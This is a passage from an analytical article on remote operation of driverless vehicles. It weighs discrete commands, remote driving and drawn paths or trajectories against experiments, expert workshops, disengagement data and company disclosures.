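Hans and Walter set a stricter requirement. They analysed a driverless truck that travels between depots, mainly on highways, and argue that remote assistance can begin only once the vehicle has stopped. If a problem arises while the truck is moving, it must stop first, which interrupts the trip and may hold up the traffic behind. Hans works for a remote driving company, and the pair did not test their argument with an experiment. They still accept that assistance is enough at weigh stations and toll stations, where the truck is standing still and the operator mainly has to interpret instructions from staff. They also prefer it for changing a route ahead of bad weather, because there is plenty of time to decide.

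The second condition is that the vehicle must be able to carry out the command, because the operator leaves the driving to it. *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* acknowledges that harsh weather such as heavy rain would still call for manual driving. According to Hans and Walter, a remote assistant can get a truck past one confusing spot, but not along miles of road without lane markings, because advice does not give the truck the ability it lacks. The truck would start moving and then need help again.

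A person may not be able to remotely drive a vehicle that fails this condition. In fog, for example, the remote driver relies on the same cameras as the vehicle. Hans and Walter acknowledge that bad visibility limits both methods, though they think people are better at interpreting a half-hidden lane marking or a snow-covered traffic light.

A single command can be enough even when the vehicle's perception has failed, as when it stops for an obstacle that isn't there. The operator corrects that one error, and the rest of the system works. Brecht and colleagues accordingly recommend assistance where the operator can stand in for a specific part of the system, such as perception or path planning. This kind of help is enough only if the vehicle can then manage the rest itself.

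The vocabulary condition requires more than having a command on the menu. "U-turn" was there, but the vehicle could not make one on that road. "Progress slowly" was possible but had several meanings. Designers can fix these two faults by checking each command against the map and defining it exactly. The menu had no command for swerving around the motorcycle, but that case is really a failure of the first condition. Adding the command would not solve the problem, because the motorcycle would have arrived before the operator found the button.

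The reason for the request matters because the same alarm can require opposite responses. A vehicle that reports an obstacle should continue if it is on a tiled street, but not if it is at a fallen tree. Tener and Lanir propose that the operator should be able to overrule the vehicle when only a "logical" constraint holds it back, such as a shadow or a solid line, and never when there is a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle. The solid line fits this rule well, but the shadow is harder because the vehicle stopped when it could not tell the shadow from something solid. The operator must therefore determine which it is before the rule can apply.

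The Munich workshop offers a partial check on these conditions, with experts whom Brecht and colleagues recruited separately. They watched five simulated scenarios and ranked the six methods for each. They preferred forms of assistance in three:

- The vehicle stops in a one-way street for an obstacle that bad weather has made it imagine.
- It waits at a junction to give way to a parked car.
- It stands behind a double-parked car because the way round crosses a solid line.

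In each of these, the scene stays much the same, and the vehicle lacks one fact or one permission. The experts rated assistance and driving about equally for an unmapped construction site. For a left turn across busy oncoming traffic, they clearly favoured driving, and half of them voted that correcting the vehicle's perception could not solve the problem. These results fit the conditions, but the workshop shares a weakness with the Haifa studies: the experts rated methods after watching recordings and did not operate anything.

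### The ten scenarios

The ten scenarios that Tener and Lanir used to collect their commands can also be sorted by these conditions. The entries below are judgements based on the scenario descriptions and the participants' comments, so some could prove wrong in a trial with a moving vehicle.

| Scenario | Nearly static? | Can the vehicle perceive and steer? | Suitable command | Reason known? | Are commands adequate? |
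|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street paved with tiles | Yes | Yes, once it knows the surface is safe | "Continue" | The operator can see it | Yes |
| Fallen tree | Yes | Yes, if the ground is firm | "Bypass" | Yes | Yes, where there is a way round |
| Passenger who feels unwell | Yes | Yes | "Pull over" or "reroute" | After talking to the passenger | Yes |
| Slow vehicle ahead | It moves, but predictably | Yes | "Bypass" | Yes | Usually, if the vehicle can judge oncoming traffic |
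| Animal in the road | It may move at any moment | Yes | "Wait", "honk" or "bypass" | If the vehicle or operator recognises the animal | Usually, as the vehicle can wait |
| Confusing lane markings | Yes | In part | "Follow orange lane" | If the vehicle detects both sets | For a short stretch |
| Police officer redirecting traffic | It changes with the officer's signals | Yes | "Turn" or "reroute" | The operator must read the signals | If the instruction stays the same |
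| Merge into heavy traffic | No | Yes, but it finds no gap | None that allows a sudden change of plan | Yes | No |
| Bad visibility | Hard to tell | No | "Pull over" | Yes | For stopping, not for continuing |
| Flat tyre | Yes | It can perceive but barely drive | "Pull over" | Yes | For making the vehicle safe, not for finishing the trip |

Commands seem well suited to the first three cases, because the operator has time to think, the vehicle can do the driving, and one or two decisions are enough. The fallen tree belongs in this group only if the vehicle has a way around it. On the one-way road in the study, going around meant leaving the asphalt, and if the mud was too soft, the vehicle had to wait for somebody to clear the tree. "Wait" is also a command, so the method would still be adequate, though the passenger might be unhappy with the delay.

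Whether commands are enough in the next four scenarios depends on details that the scenarios' names leave out. Passing a tractor on a straight, empty road takes one "bypass" command. On a winding road, the vehicle must determine on its own whether the opposite lane will stay clear for long enough, and if it could do so reliably, it might not have requested help. An animal can wander in any direction, but the vehicle does little harm by staying still while the operator decides. Two sets of lane markings are manageable if they last for only a hundred metres and the vehicle can tell orange from white.

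In the police officer scenario, commands are adequate when the road is closed and the detour is clear. They are less suitable if the officer stops the vehicle, waves it on and stops it again, because each signal would need another command. The simulation software could not show an officer directing traffic by hand, so the participants did not face this harder case, and their confidence about police scenarios should carry less weight.

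Commands are inadequate in the last three scenarios. In the merge, the scene keeps changing, and participants asked to steer remotely more often there than in any other scenario. In bad visibility, the vehicle cannot do the driving that a command would leave to it, although "pull over" is adequate if the vehicle can still find the side of the road. The flat tyre is not a problem with commands in particular, because steering remotely would not fix it either. Counting only the scenarios in which some form of remote driving could complete the trip excludes the flat tyre and leaves nine.

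### How many requests commands could resolve

Seven of the ten scenarios pass, three fairly easily and four with a qualification. One participant in the 2025 study gave Tener and Lanir the same number, saying "We can use discrete commands in 7 out of 10 cases", and expected the other three to need manual driving. He led a programme at a large technology company and had spent three years developing remotely operated shuttles and buses. He is probably also the person who called remote driving "the last resort" in the 2024 paper, since both remarks begin with the same words about scenarios that commands cannot handle.

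The agreement with the table proves little. His estimate was an opinion, given in an interview about three scenarios, and he may have meant only "most of the time". The ten scenarios in the table are not a random sample, so a different ten could easily have given five or nine.

The share of scenario types that commands can handle can also differ from the share of requests they can handle. Suppose that two fleets each meet ten scenario types and send 1,000 requests, and that commands always work for seven of the types and never for the other three.

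| | Seven types that suit commands | Three types that do not | Requests resolved by command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 130 requests each, 910 in total | 30 requests each, 90 in total | 91% |
| Fleet B | 40 requests each, 280 in total | 240 requests each, 720 in total | 28% |

Both fleets fit the description "7 out of 10". Fleet A could manage with a few steering wheels in a corner of the control centre, while Fleet B would need remote drivers for most of its requests. The general rule is

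share resolved = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ,

where *p* is the proportion of requests that belong to each type and *c* is the proportion of that type that a command resolves. The table of ten scenarios gives a rough idea of *c*, and even there the values lie somewhere between zero and one. If commands worked in only 80 percent of the requests that seem to suit them, Fleet A's share would fall from 91 to 73 percent.

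Good figures for *p* would have to come from companies that run driverless fleets. In his letter, Senator Markey asked for similar figures, namely the number of sessions per mile or per trip and the proportion in which the operator's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. Interiano replied for Aurora that the frequency varies. May Mobility answered that its rate was changing continually as the technology progressed, and that companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead. Markey's office treated the refusals as a lack of transparency. May Mobility has a point about comparability, since companies may count requests differently, but a company could still publish its own breakdown.

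The reasons for needing help that experts gave Tener and Lanir in 2023 are only a rough guide to how often these situations occur. Of 190 mentions, 15 were of complex traffic, which includes the merge, and 22 were of weather, which includes bad visibility. Together they make up about a fifth of the total. But the experts named what came to mind, and a rare, alarming event may come up more often than a dull one that happens every day, such as a delivery van blocking a lane.

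Companies that test automated vehicles in California report disengagements, in which the automated driving system switches off or a person on board takes over. Brecht and colleagues used an analysis of 2,629 disengagements from December 2020 to November 2021, and matched the main causes to the scenarios in their workshop. The counts give a rough weighting for the experts' preferences.

| Cause | Disengagements | Matching scenario | Preferred method |
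|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 708 | Imagined obstacle in bad weather | Assistance |
| Path planning | 669 | Double-parked car beside a solid line | Assistance |
| Trajectory planning | 254 | Parked car at a junction; busy left turn | Assistance for the first, driving for the second |
| Lane detection | 157 | Unmapped construction site | About even |

Assistance won in three of the five scenarios, or 60 percent. When the scenarios are weighted by these disengagements, the first two rows alone account for 1,377 of 1,788, or 77 percent. Weighting matters, but 77 percent is not an estimate of how often commands would work. The calculation assumes that every disengagement resembles the scenario beside it. Object detection failures include objects that the vehicle missed, and a driverless vehicle will not request help with an object it has missed. Assistance in the workshop also covered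 more than choosing a command. The table leaves out 294 disengagements due to localisation, where the vehicle loses track of its own position, because the workshop had no scenario for them.

The frequency of each problem type also varies between analyses. Brecht and colleagues present the 2021 counts alongside an analysis of reports from 2014 to 2020, in which path planning and trajectory planning each have about 7,500 entries and perception has 1,320. Those figures add up to more than the stated total of 9,511, so they can't be separate shares. But if trajectory planning were as common as path planning, busy left turns and similar problems could be a much larger part of the work, and the case for relying on commands would be weaker.

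All of these disengagements came from test vehicles, years before the present fleets, and the mix of problems changes as the software improves. At Motional, static obstacles fell from about 90 percent of remote interactions to about 6 percent. If commands resolved 90 percent of the obstacle requests and half of all others, the share of requests they resolved would have fallen from 86 percent to 52 percent over that period, even though no command became less effective.

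## The case for letting the operator drive

Experienced operators are most inclined to drive remotely at a busy junction. Five of the seven people in the follow-up to *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* preferred remote driving for merging into heavy traffic, as did four of the 14 in Tener and Lanir's 2025 study. One of them, an army officer, said she wanted the vehicle to carry out each action immediately and to let her change it partway through. A stop button would not be enough, because she might have to swerve if a motorcycle entered the junction.

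### Why a merge is different

Cross traffic at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a gap of 80 metres lasts less than six seconds. An operator who takes two seconds to find and tap a command has used a third of the gap before the vehicle moves. A remote driver can wait with a foot over the pedal, set off when the gap arrives, and brake if an approaching car speeds up. Drivers also edge forward at junctions to see whether somebody will give way, then go or stop depending on the response.

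The experts at the Munich workshop took a similar view of the left turn across oncoming traffic. They ranked "shared control" first and ordinary remote driving second, according to Brecht and colleagues. In shared control, the operator uses a wheel and pedals, and software alters any input that would cause a collision. Choosing between paths that the vehicle suggests, which is close to giving a discrete command, came fourth of six.

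The Haifa figures are weaker evidence than they look. They include only people who expressed the preference in an interview, so others may have agreed without mentioning it. Three of the four in the 2025 study had operated military vehicles with a wheel and pedals, and Tener and Lanir noticed that participants sometimes favoured systems they already knew. The 2025 participants chose commands for the merge in a clickable prototype, but nobody in either study guided or drove a moving vehicle through it.

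A command might also solve the problem in some cases. In the Munich scenario, the vehicle does not take a usable gap. If developers have set it to wait for a larger gap than it needs, the operator could tell it to accept a smaller one. Two participants in the 2024 study suggested an "aggressive driving mode" for merging. The vehicle would then time the manoeuvre itself, using sensors that track approaching cars without a network delay. But if the vehicle predicts other drivers' behaviour poorly, a smaller gap leaves less room for its mistakes.

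### Driving with buttons

The same officer distinguished commands that hand over a whole manoeuvre, such as "Bypass from Left", from those that take effect at once, such as "progress slowly". An operator who crosses a junction by repeatedly tapping "progress slowly" has only one speed and cannot steer or brake gradually. Drawing a path across the junction would avoid the repeated taps, but the officer objected that this creates "something static in a dynamic world".

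An operator who uses buttons instead of a wheel may still be driving. Shi and colleagues state that the design of the operator's workplace does not determine whether a person is driving or assisting. In their account, remote driving requires sustained monitoring, and the remote driver has to avoid collisions, possibly with help from software. If a vehicle moves whenever the operator taps "progress slowly" and the operator has to watch for traffic, the operator is in effect driving, and needs a driver's training and a connection good enough for driving. The same tap is assistance if the automated driving system checks that each movement is safe.

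### When the automated driving system cannot drive

The other main argument for remote driving is that it can work when the automation does not, as in heavy rain. The test vehicle in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) passes control to a remote driver when its software cannot match what it perceives to known data, for instance because its estimated uncertainty is too high.

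An automated driving system can work properly but not be designed for the road ahead. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people remotely drove a simulated car whose automation worked only on motorways. After an accident blocked the motorway, the operator had to take the next exit, follow a detour and rejoin further on. A "reroute" command could set the detour, but the car could not drive it on its own. Brecht and colleagues likewise favour remote driving for longer distances, where an assistant would have to make one decision after another.

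Whether remote driving can help depends on which part has failed. A vehicle that has lost its lidar but still has clear cameras is a good candidate. Heavy rain may blur the cameras too, and Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) point out in *Revisiting Direct Control* that darkness and sun glare also degrade camera images. If the steering or brakes have failed, no method of remote operation will complete the trip. Brecht and colleagues judged that remote operation could not resolve actuator or general software faults, which caused 272 of the 2,629 disengagements in the Californian data they used.

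### What makes remote driving hard

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology compared driving remotely with driving from inside the vehicle. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) reports that both driving performance and the driving experience were significantly worse remotely.

Remote drivers cannot feel the vehicle move, which might explain the problem, so the researchers also tested "motion feedback", in which a moving seat or platform reproduces acceleration, braking and cornering. It made no noticeable difference at low speeds. They have not yet studied higher speeds, where the forces are stronger and drivers may rely on them more. According to the 2024 Haifa paper, studies suggest that head-mounted displays make operators feel more present but may not improve their driving.

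Better displays can help operators judge distance, which is difficult with ordinary video because it lacks depth. Kuczma and colleagues had 18 people remotely drive a full-size vehicle around a 40-metre course that included parking, a tight turn, an obstacle to avoid and a line to stop at. Each person tried three displays in turn: camera pictures, a raised view built from lidar data, and camera pictures combined with a lidar view from above. The combination shortened completion times and reduced workload. The participants used a handheld radio controller, and 13 had little or no experience of remote operation, so trained operators at a wheel might benefit less.

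The vehicle was the only thing moving on that course. An overhead view that shows the distance to a parked car may not show how fast another car is approaching, and a remote driver has to judge both distance and speed before merging. Merging is therefore both the strongest case for remote driving and one of the situations where its known weaknesses matter most. Shared control could prevent some of the resulting mistakes if the vehicle's own sensors are working.

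Remote driving also takes up nearly all of an operator's attention. Three participants in Tener and Lanir's 2025 study said the video was so dominant that operators might miss a warning at the edge of the screen. In the simulator study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, delay and poor video each added to drivers' load but affected their performance only modestly.

### What experiments have measured

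Brecht and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2024 and found only one experiment that compared remote driving with assistance on the same task. The assistance consisted of correcting the vehicle's perception, which put less mental load on operators than ordinary remote driving. This result supports assistance when a vehicle has stopped for an imaginary obstacle, but it provides little evidence about the busy left turn, where there may be no perception error to correct.

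A later Munich experiment came closer to comparing the methods directly, although it did not include discrete commands. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024), seven experts guided a one-tenth scale vehicle around a track about 30 metres long. Each completed one lap with a steering wheel, one with a mouse and keyboard, and one with a stylus and touchscreen. They controlled direction and speed together with the steering wheel. With the other two interfaces, they first marked points for the vehicle to follow and then controlled only its speed. Afterwards they filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

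| Input device | Median time | Collisions | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 80 s | 0 | 52.9 | 22.9 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 22.9 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 101 s | 0 | 35.7 | 5.3 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 8.6 |
| Touchscreen | 111 s | 0 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 19.3 | 29.3 | 14.7 |

The wheel was clearly faster. The test comparing it with the mouse and keyboard gave a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible with seven people, so all seven were quicker with the wheel. The vehicle's top speed was 0.35 metres per second, at which 30 metres takes about 86 seconds. People using the wheel must have driven at nearly full speed throughout, and the extra 21 or 31 seconds were probably spent mostly on marking the path.

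The difference in workload is less certain. The median overall score was 53 with the wheel and 34 with the mouse and keyboard. Wolf and colleagues call this difference significant but report a p-value of 0.2033, well above the usual limit of 0.05. It seems unlikely that they meant 0.0203, because their effect size of 0.514 fits the larger value. With seven people, a p-value of 0.02 would go with an effect size of about 0.88. Even so, the experts liked the wheel least of the three.

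Some of that dislike may have been due to the equipment. The wheel had buttons for speed instead of pedals, and people made mistakes in bends because the buttons were hard to reach. The track also suited path guidance, since it was fairly wide and nothing unexpected happened on it. One participant felt better able to respond to surprises with the wheel, but the experiment didn't test this. Wolf and colleagues recommend the wheel when time is short and a marked path otherwise.

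These times also cast doubt on what experts expect. In the Munich workshop, experts ranked ordinary remote driving last of six methods for completion time, just behind drawing a trajectory. Yet remote driving was faster than specifying a path in this experiment and in an earlier simulation that Brecht and colleagues cite. The measures may differ, because the workshop defined completion time as the whole period from the request appearing on the screen until the operator could stop watching. Still, the expectation that a "bypass" command will save time also needs to be tested experimentally.

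Other research has not filled this gap. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares several methods at road works but leaves out remote driving because of its limitations. In their 2025 paper, Tener and Lanir were still planning a comparison. They intend to have non-experts resolve several situations both by driving remotely and by giving commands, while a researcher secretly plays the part of the software that suggests commands. Untrained people may well find a menu easier than a remote steering wheel, so the results could underestimate what professional drivers can do. The experiment would also need a scene that changes after the operator has acted, because the case for driving is strongest there.

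### What companies permit

Tesla and Waymo, the only two companies that told Senator Edward J. Markey they had a way to move a vehicle directly, would not allow a remote driver to merge into fast traffic. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph, a limit that Markey's office singled out for concern. A car joining 30 mph traffic at that speed would force the vehicles behind it to brake.

Waymo's 2 mph tool is even more restricted, and by February 2026 the company had used it only in training. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and safety incidents, could use it. At 2 mph, a car takes about 11 seconds to travel ten metres.

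Low speed limits make sense because remote driving is hard. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and the operator has more time to notice a mistake. But with such low limits, these companies' experience cannot show whether remote drivers merge safely. The companies were also answering a senator worried about remote workers, so they had good reason to emphasise how little those workers control.

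Elsewhere, the start-ups Vay and Fernride have built their first business models on remote driving, according to Wolf and colleagues. In Germany, an ordinance has provided a legal framework for trials of remotely driven vehicles on public roads since 1 December 2025, according to DLR. These services could eventually provide the evidence on remote driving in ordinary traffic that robotaxi companies lack.

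### A station with both methods

Tener and Lanir propose a hybrid station, with a wheel and pedals beside the command tablet and a button to switch between them. The tablet shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control. One participant misread this display and thought control had passed to the passenger. The mistake was harmless in a prototype made of still pictures, but on a real road it could leave a moving vehicle with nobody steering.

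The Munich experts also wanted both methods. Although assistance did better on four of five measures and in three of five scenarios, they ranked shared control first overall because it could deal with the widest range of problems. Brecht and colleagues recommend combining it with two forms of assistance, in which the operator chooses a suggested path or corrects the vehicle's perception. Under shared control, however, if the vehicle has stopped for an obstacle that isn't there, its collision-prevention software may also stop the operator from driving on. The operator therefore needs a way to overrule the vehicle's perception while driving.

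Switching from commands to driving is easiest while the vehicle is standing still. An operator who sends it into a junction with "progress slowly" and then sees a motorcycle has a second or two to drop the tablet, grab the wheel and work out how fast the vehicle is moving. The operator should therefore decide whether to drive before the vehicle enters the junction. Tener and Lanir want the system to suggest the better method for each situation, but the suggestion would help only if it came in time for that decision.

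Keeping up the skill may cost more than the equipment. If an operator handled 200 requests a week and one in 200 required driving, the operator would drive remotely once a week, perhaps for a minute, and usually in a situation that neither the vehicle nor the commands could resolve. As the vehicles improved, the operator would get even less practice. Wolf and colleagues conclude from the high workload that people who use the wheel urgently need training. Regular simulator sessions could provide it, but operators cannot answer requests during them.

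Wolf and colleagues expect steering wheels to become unnecessary as automation improves, and they looked for input devices that could work for both assistance and occasional driving. A mouse and keyboard would be cheaper and are already familiar. But their participants disagreed about whether a person can plan points while watching the road, and merging requires both.

A control centre could instead keep a few specialist drivers, much as Waymo reserves its tool for one team. In the 2024 follow-up, one operator asked for a way to pass on a problem she could not solve. The specialists would get more driving practice, and the other operators would not need any, or a wheel. But the vehicle must wait while a second person connects and makes sense of the scene. That delay is acceptable for a car stuck behind a fallen tree, but a fleet whose vehicles often get stuck at busy junctions would do better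 to send those requests straight to the specialists.

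## The case for drawing a path instead of choosing a command

An operator who finds no suitable command may only need to mark a path for the vehicle, not steer it remotely. The argument for this method is that a fixed list of commands is too coarse. "Bypass from left" specifies the side on which to pass, but not that the vehicle should keep well clear of an open door or use the bus bay further on.

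A drawn path can include such details. If an operator places six points along a lane, each at one of seven positions half a metre apart, there are 7⁶, or 117,649, possible paths. Most would be useless, but no menu could list all the useful ones. However, drawing a path takes more work than choosing a command, and the operator needs a better picture of the road.

Companies also tend to show path guidance in public. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) observes that media presentations of remote assistance mostly show operators entering waypoints, or something similar, with a mouse and keyboard. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a New York Times description of a Zoox technician drawing a line with a mouse to send a car around a construction zone. *Vehicle Control and Guidance*, a Zoox patent application by Caldwell, Gogna and colleagues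 (2020), describes guidance made up of points and the direction the vehicle should face at each one.

### Points, lines and speeds

The simplest version uses single points. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how the operator clicks them on a camera image or a map and software joins them into a path. The vehicle then plans its own movement along the path, accounting for what its sensors detect, so it may deviate slightly from the points.

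Wolf and colleagues describe tools of this kind from Motional, Zoox and Cruise, a former robotaxi company. All three show video beside a simplified view of the road and use colours to mark whatever blocks the vehicle. Cruise's operators could also attach a condition to a path, such as waiting until nearby objects cleared or a traffic light turned green.

Drawing a line is similar, but the operator drags the mouse instead of clicking. In the simulator built for *Introducing ROADS*, software turned the line into evenly spaced points and blocked abrupt reversals. A second line could extend the first or replace part of it, depending on where it began and ended. The vehicle controlled its speed and avoided collisions, but nothing checked whether the line led out of the road works. The vehicle started following the line as soon as the operator released the mouse button, which saved a step but left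 no time to review the path.

The operator can also send a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for each part. Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, built such a system with a review stage:

1. The operator clicks points as far as the goal.
2. Software fits a smooth curve through them and adds speeds, so that the vehicle accelerates, holds a steady speed and brakes within set limits.
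3. The vehicle checks that the data are intact and the trajectory is feasible and safe. If the check fails, the operator has to create a new one.
4. The operator approves the trajectory, or rejects it if the traffic has changed.
5. The vehicle follows it while the operator watches, ready to trigger an emergency stop.

The vehicle also stops by itself if it loses the connection. Majstorovic and colleagues classify this method as remote driving because the operator remains responsible for safety throughout, even without using a steering wheel.

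Researchers tried the system on a test track near Aachen, with passengers on board. One experienced operator guided a prototype taxi through a construction site, covering a straight-line distance of about 60 metres, seven times with a wheel and pedals and then seven times with a planned trajectory. The runs averaged 56.7 seconds with the wheel and pedals and 72.6 seconds with the trajectory, including 21.4 seconds of planning. Driving alone took less time with the trajectory, at 51.2 seconds, even though the paths were longer and kept further from the obstacles. But the operator had driven through the site seven times before planning the first trajectory, so someone new to the scene might need longer.

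In the 2024 miniature-vehicle experiment by Wolf and colleagues, marking a path was also slower than using the wheel, and nobody had a collision with either method. The median usability score was 77.5 out of 100 when people marked the path with a mouse, but only 65 with a stylus on a touchscreen. The experts used a mouse every day, which may explain the gap, but the lower stylus score is still a concern for designs that put path drawing on a tablet, as Tener and Lanir's does.

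### Changing where the vehicle may drive

An operator may know which area is safe without knowing the best line through it. In a method that the 2022 survey credits to Schitz and colleagues, the operator's clicks create a corridor, and the vehicle plans its own trajectory inside it. Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, let the operator edit the limits that the vehicle's planner already uses. In simplified form, a trajectory must satisfy

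E_right(θ) + R ≤ e ≤ E_left(θ) − R, and θ ≤ θ_stop.

Here θ is the distance along the road, and *e* is how far the vehicle's centre lies to the left of a reference line. *R* is about half the vehicle's width, the two *E* values are the edges of the drivable area, and θ_stop is the point the vehicle may not pass.

Suppose that a car 2 metres wide is in a lane that extends 1.75 metres to each side of the reference line, and a concrete barrier covers everything except the rightmost 1.5 metres. Measured in metres from the reference line, with negative values to the right, the free space runs from −1.75 to −0.25. The centre of the car must be at least 1 metre from each edge, so it would have to be at −0.75 or further left and also at −1.25 or further right, which is impossible. If the operator adds a shoulder 2.5 metres wide, the right edge moves to −4.25 and the centre can be anywhere between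 −3.25 and −1.25, but the operator has not chosen a path within that range.

Le Large and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a barrier had fallen off a truck and solid lines ran along both sides of the lane. The operator drew a polygon over the shoulder, the planner proposed a trajectory through it, and the operator approved it. In their other case, the vehicle had mistaken a smoking manhole cover for an obstacle. The operator moved θ_stop beyond it, which took 26 seconds from the assistance request, then took another four seconds to approve the trajectory and watched for 17 more before handing back control. Handling the request therefore took 47 seconds, more than a third of it spent watching, but one demonstration is not enough to tell how long operators would usually take.

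### Routes the vehicle proposes

The vehicle can also draw the paths and leave the choice to the operator. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) presents a system in which a stuck vehicle adds the obstacles to its map, then searches for routes over areas it may not normally use, such as a bus driveway or a parking area. It usually offers up to three routes, each with a note of the rule it would relax. The operator picks one and takes responsibility for breaking that rule. The vehicle remains responsible for safety and can stop and request help again at any point.

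The system highlights the route with the lowest cost. For each section of road,

cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ ÷ preference,

where the weights *w* balance a short route against a desirable one. In the first tests, the order of preference was bus driveway, parking area, pavement, off-road ground and, last, crossing a solid line. This order can produce strange recommendations. Suppose that *w₁* is 1, *w₂* is 100, and the preference values are 2 for the pavement and 1 for the solid line. A 60-metre route along the pavement then costs 110, while a 40-metre route across the line costs 140. The system would highlight the pavement even if the opposite lane were empty, and the operator would have to notice and choose the other route.

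Choosing a proposed route takes as little effort as giving a discrete command, but the vehicle bases the options on the scene instead of a fixed set of commands. This addresses much of the complaint that commands are too coarse, as long as the vehicle can find a good route to propose.

### Correcting what the vehicle has detected

Sometimes the vehicle has only misjudged an object and needs neither a path nor more room. The 2022 survey by Majstorović and colleagues describes a method that Feiler and Diermeyer proposed for such cases. The vehicle sends the operator its list of objects and a map of occupied space. The operator compares these with the video, draws a polygon around the object, and classifies the area as free space or an obstacle. If this clears the planned path, the vehicle drives on.

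Tener and Lanir's prototype includes a similar tool, which in one example lets the vehicle drive on the pavement. The vehicle was right about the pavement, so the operator is not correcting a mistake but giving permission, much as Le Large and colleagues' operator did with the shoulder.

Brecht and colleagues report that the experts at the Munich workshop placed this method first or joint first of six in three scenarios and last in the other two, the unmapped construction site and the busy left turn. It works when the vehicle has stopped because it misperceived one object. At a construction site, the whole road layout may be wrong, and correcting it object by object would take longer than marking a way through.

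### Twenty-three people at the road works

The largest comparison of these methods is *Introducing ROADS*, in which 23 people guided simulated vehicles through road works on a three-lane road. They chose proposed routes, placed single points or drew lines, while one to four vehicles requested help at once. Each person tried all twelve combinations, with 120 seconds for each. The study's terms can mislead, because "path planning" means choosing a proposed route and "trajectory guidance" means drawing a line without setting a speed.

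| | Proposed routes | Single points | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of preference | First | Second | Third |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usefulness (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| Satisfaction (lower is better) | −1.20 | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| Fewest inputs to clear the road works without zooming | 3 | 7 | 10 |

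Participants left the most requests unresolved when they drew lines, and the gap between the methods widened sharply with four vehicles. Choosing proposed routes did best on every measure, according to the paper's discussion. The "lower satisfaction" reported for this method in the abstract refers to a lower score, which is better on this scale.

The last row of the table explains some of the difference. Each vehicle had to travel 600 metres, but the operator could see only 200 metres ahead, so people who drew lines had to keep adding to them. Drawing would compare much better on a task that might take a single stroke, such as getting past a fallen tree. The participants also had no experience of remote operation and were 24 years old on average. Professionals who draw paths every day might find it less demanding.

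A more important limitation is that the simulator always offered at least one correct route, whereas real vehicles often request help because they cannot find one. The Munich workshop suggests that this matters. Its experts preferred proposed routes to single points overall, and rated the routes better on everything except controllability. But they ranked single points higher for the unmapped construction site, where the vehicle could not detect the lanes, and for the busy left turn.

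*Introducing ROADS* did not test discrete commands, so it does not show that paths are better. The researchers left out buttons such as "switch lane" so that every method would work without clear lanes. If anything, the results favour commands, since the most successful method was the closest to a command and let people recognise a good option instead of creating one.

### A fixed path among moving traffic

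The army officer in Tener and Lanir's study objected that plotting a path creates something static in a dynamic world. In the test near Aachen, planning took about 21 seconds and driving about 51, so the plan could be more than a minute old by the time the taxi reached the last point. The site had no moving traffic, but on an ordinary street a bus could have arrived and left in that time.

Supporters of path guidance can reply that the vehicle need not follow the path blindly. When given single points, it can move aside for a pedestrian or wait for a cyclist. It can reject a path that has become unsafe, and the operator can cancel one before approving it. Conditions like Cruise's also let the operator plan for some changes, for example by drawing a path for the vehicle to use when the light turns green.

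This addresses the worry about collisions better than the worry about progress. If a van parks across the path, a vehicle that plans its own movement may find a way round, but one following an exact trajectory can only stop and request another. Majstorović and colleagues warn in their survey that single points can lead to stop-and-go driving. Adding points as the vehicle moves might prevent this, but Wolf and colleagues consider it risky because the operator would have to plan and watch the road at the same time. They suggest fixing the length of the path once the vehicle sets off.

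Letting the vehicle deviate from the path can also cause problems. If an operator draws a wide curve to avoid wet concrete that the sensors don't recognise, a vehicle that smooths out the curve will drive through the concrete. A corridor handles this better, because the operator can leave the concrete outside its edges and let the vehicle choose any line within them. But a corridor can also become out of date, and Le Large and colleagues say they still have to investigate how changing surroundings affect the operator's input.

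### Passing an ambulance in a traffic jam

Tener and Lanir write that a drawn path would be better than a command in some cases, such as passing an ambulance in a traffic jam. Suppose the ambulance has stopped in the right-hand lane of a street with two lanes in the same direction, and paramedics are bringing a stretcher out of its rear doors. A driverless taxi is waiting behind the ambulance. A queue of cars is creeping forward in the left lane, and there is an empty bus bay to the right.

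With commands, the operator can tap "Bypass from Left", and the taxi will wait for someone in the queue to let it in. "Bypass from Right" would be quicker, but the taxi may reject the command if its map marks the bay as off limits. If it accepts, it will pass at its usual distance from obstacles, which may be too close to someone stepping backwards with a stretcher. With a drawn path, the operator can place five points that lead into the bay, along its far side and back into the lane beyond the ambulance. This would take roughly 16 seconds at the pace of the operator near Aachen, who needed about 21 seconds for six or seven points.

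| | "Bypass from Right" | Drawn path |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's actions | One tap, then watching | About five clicks, a review and approval, then watching |
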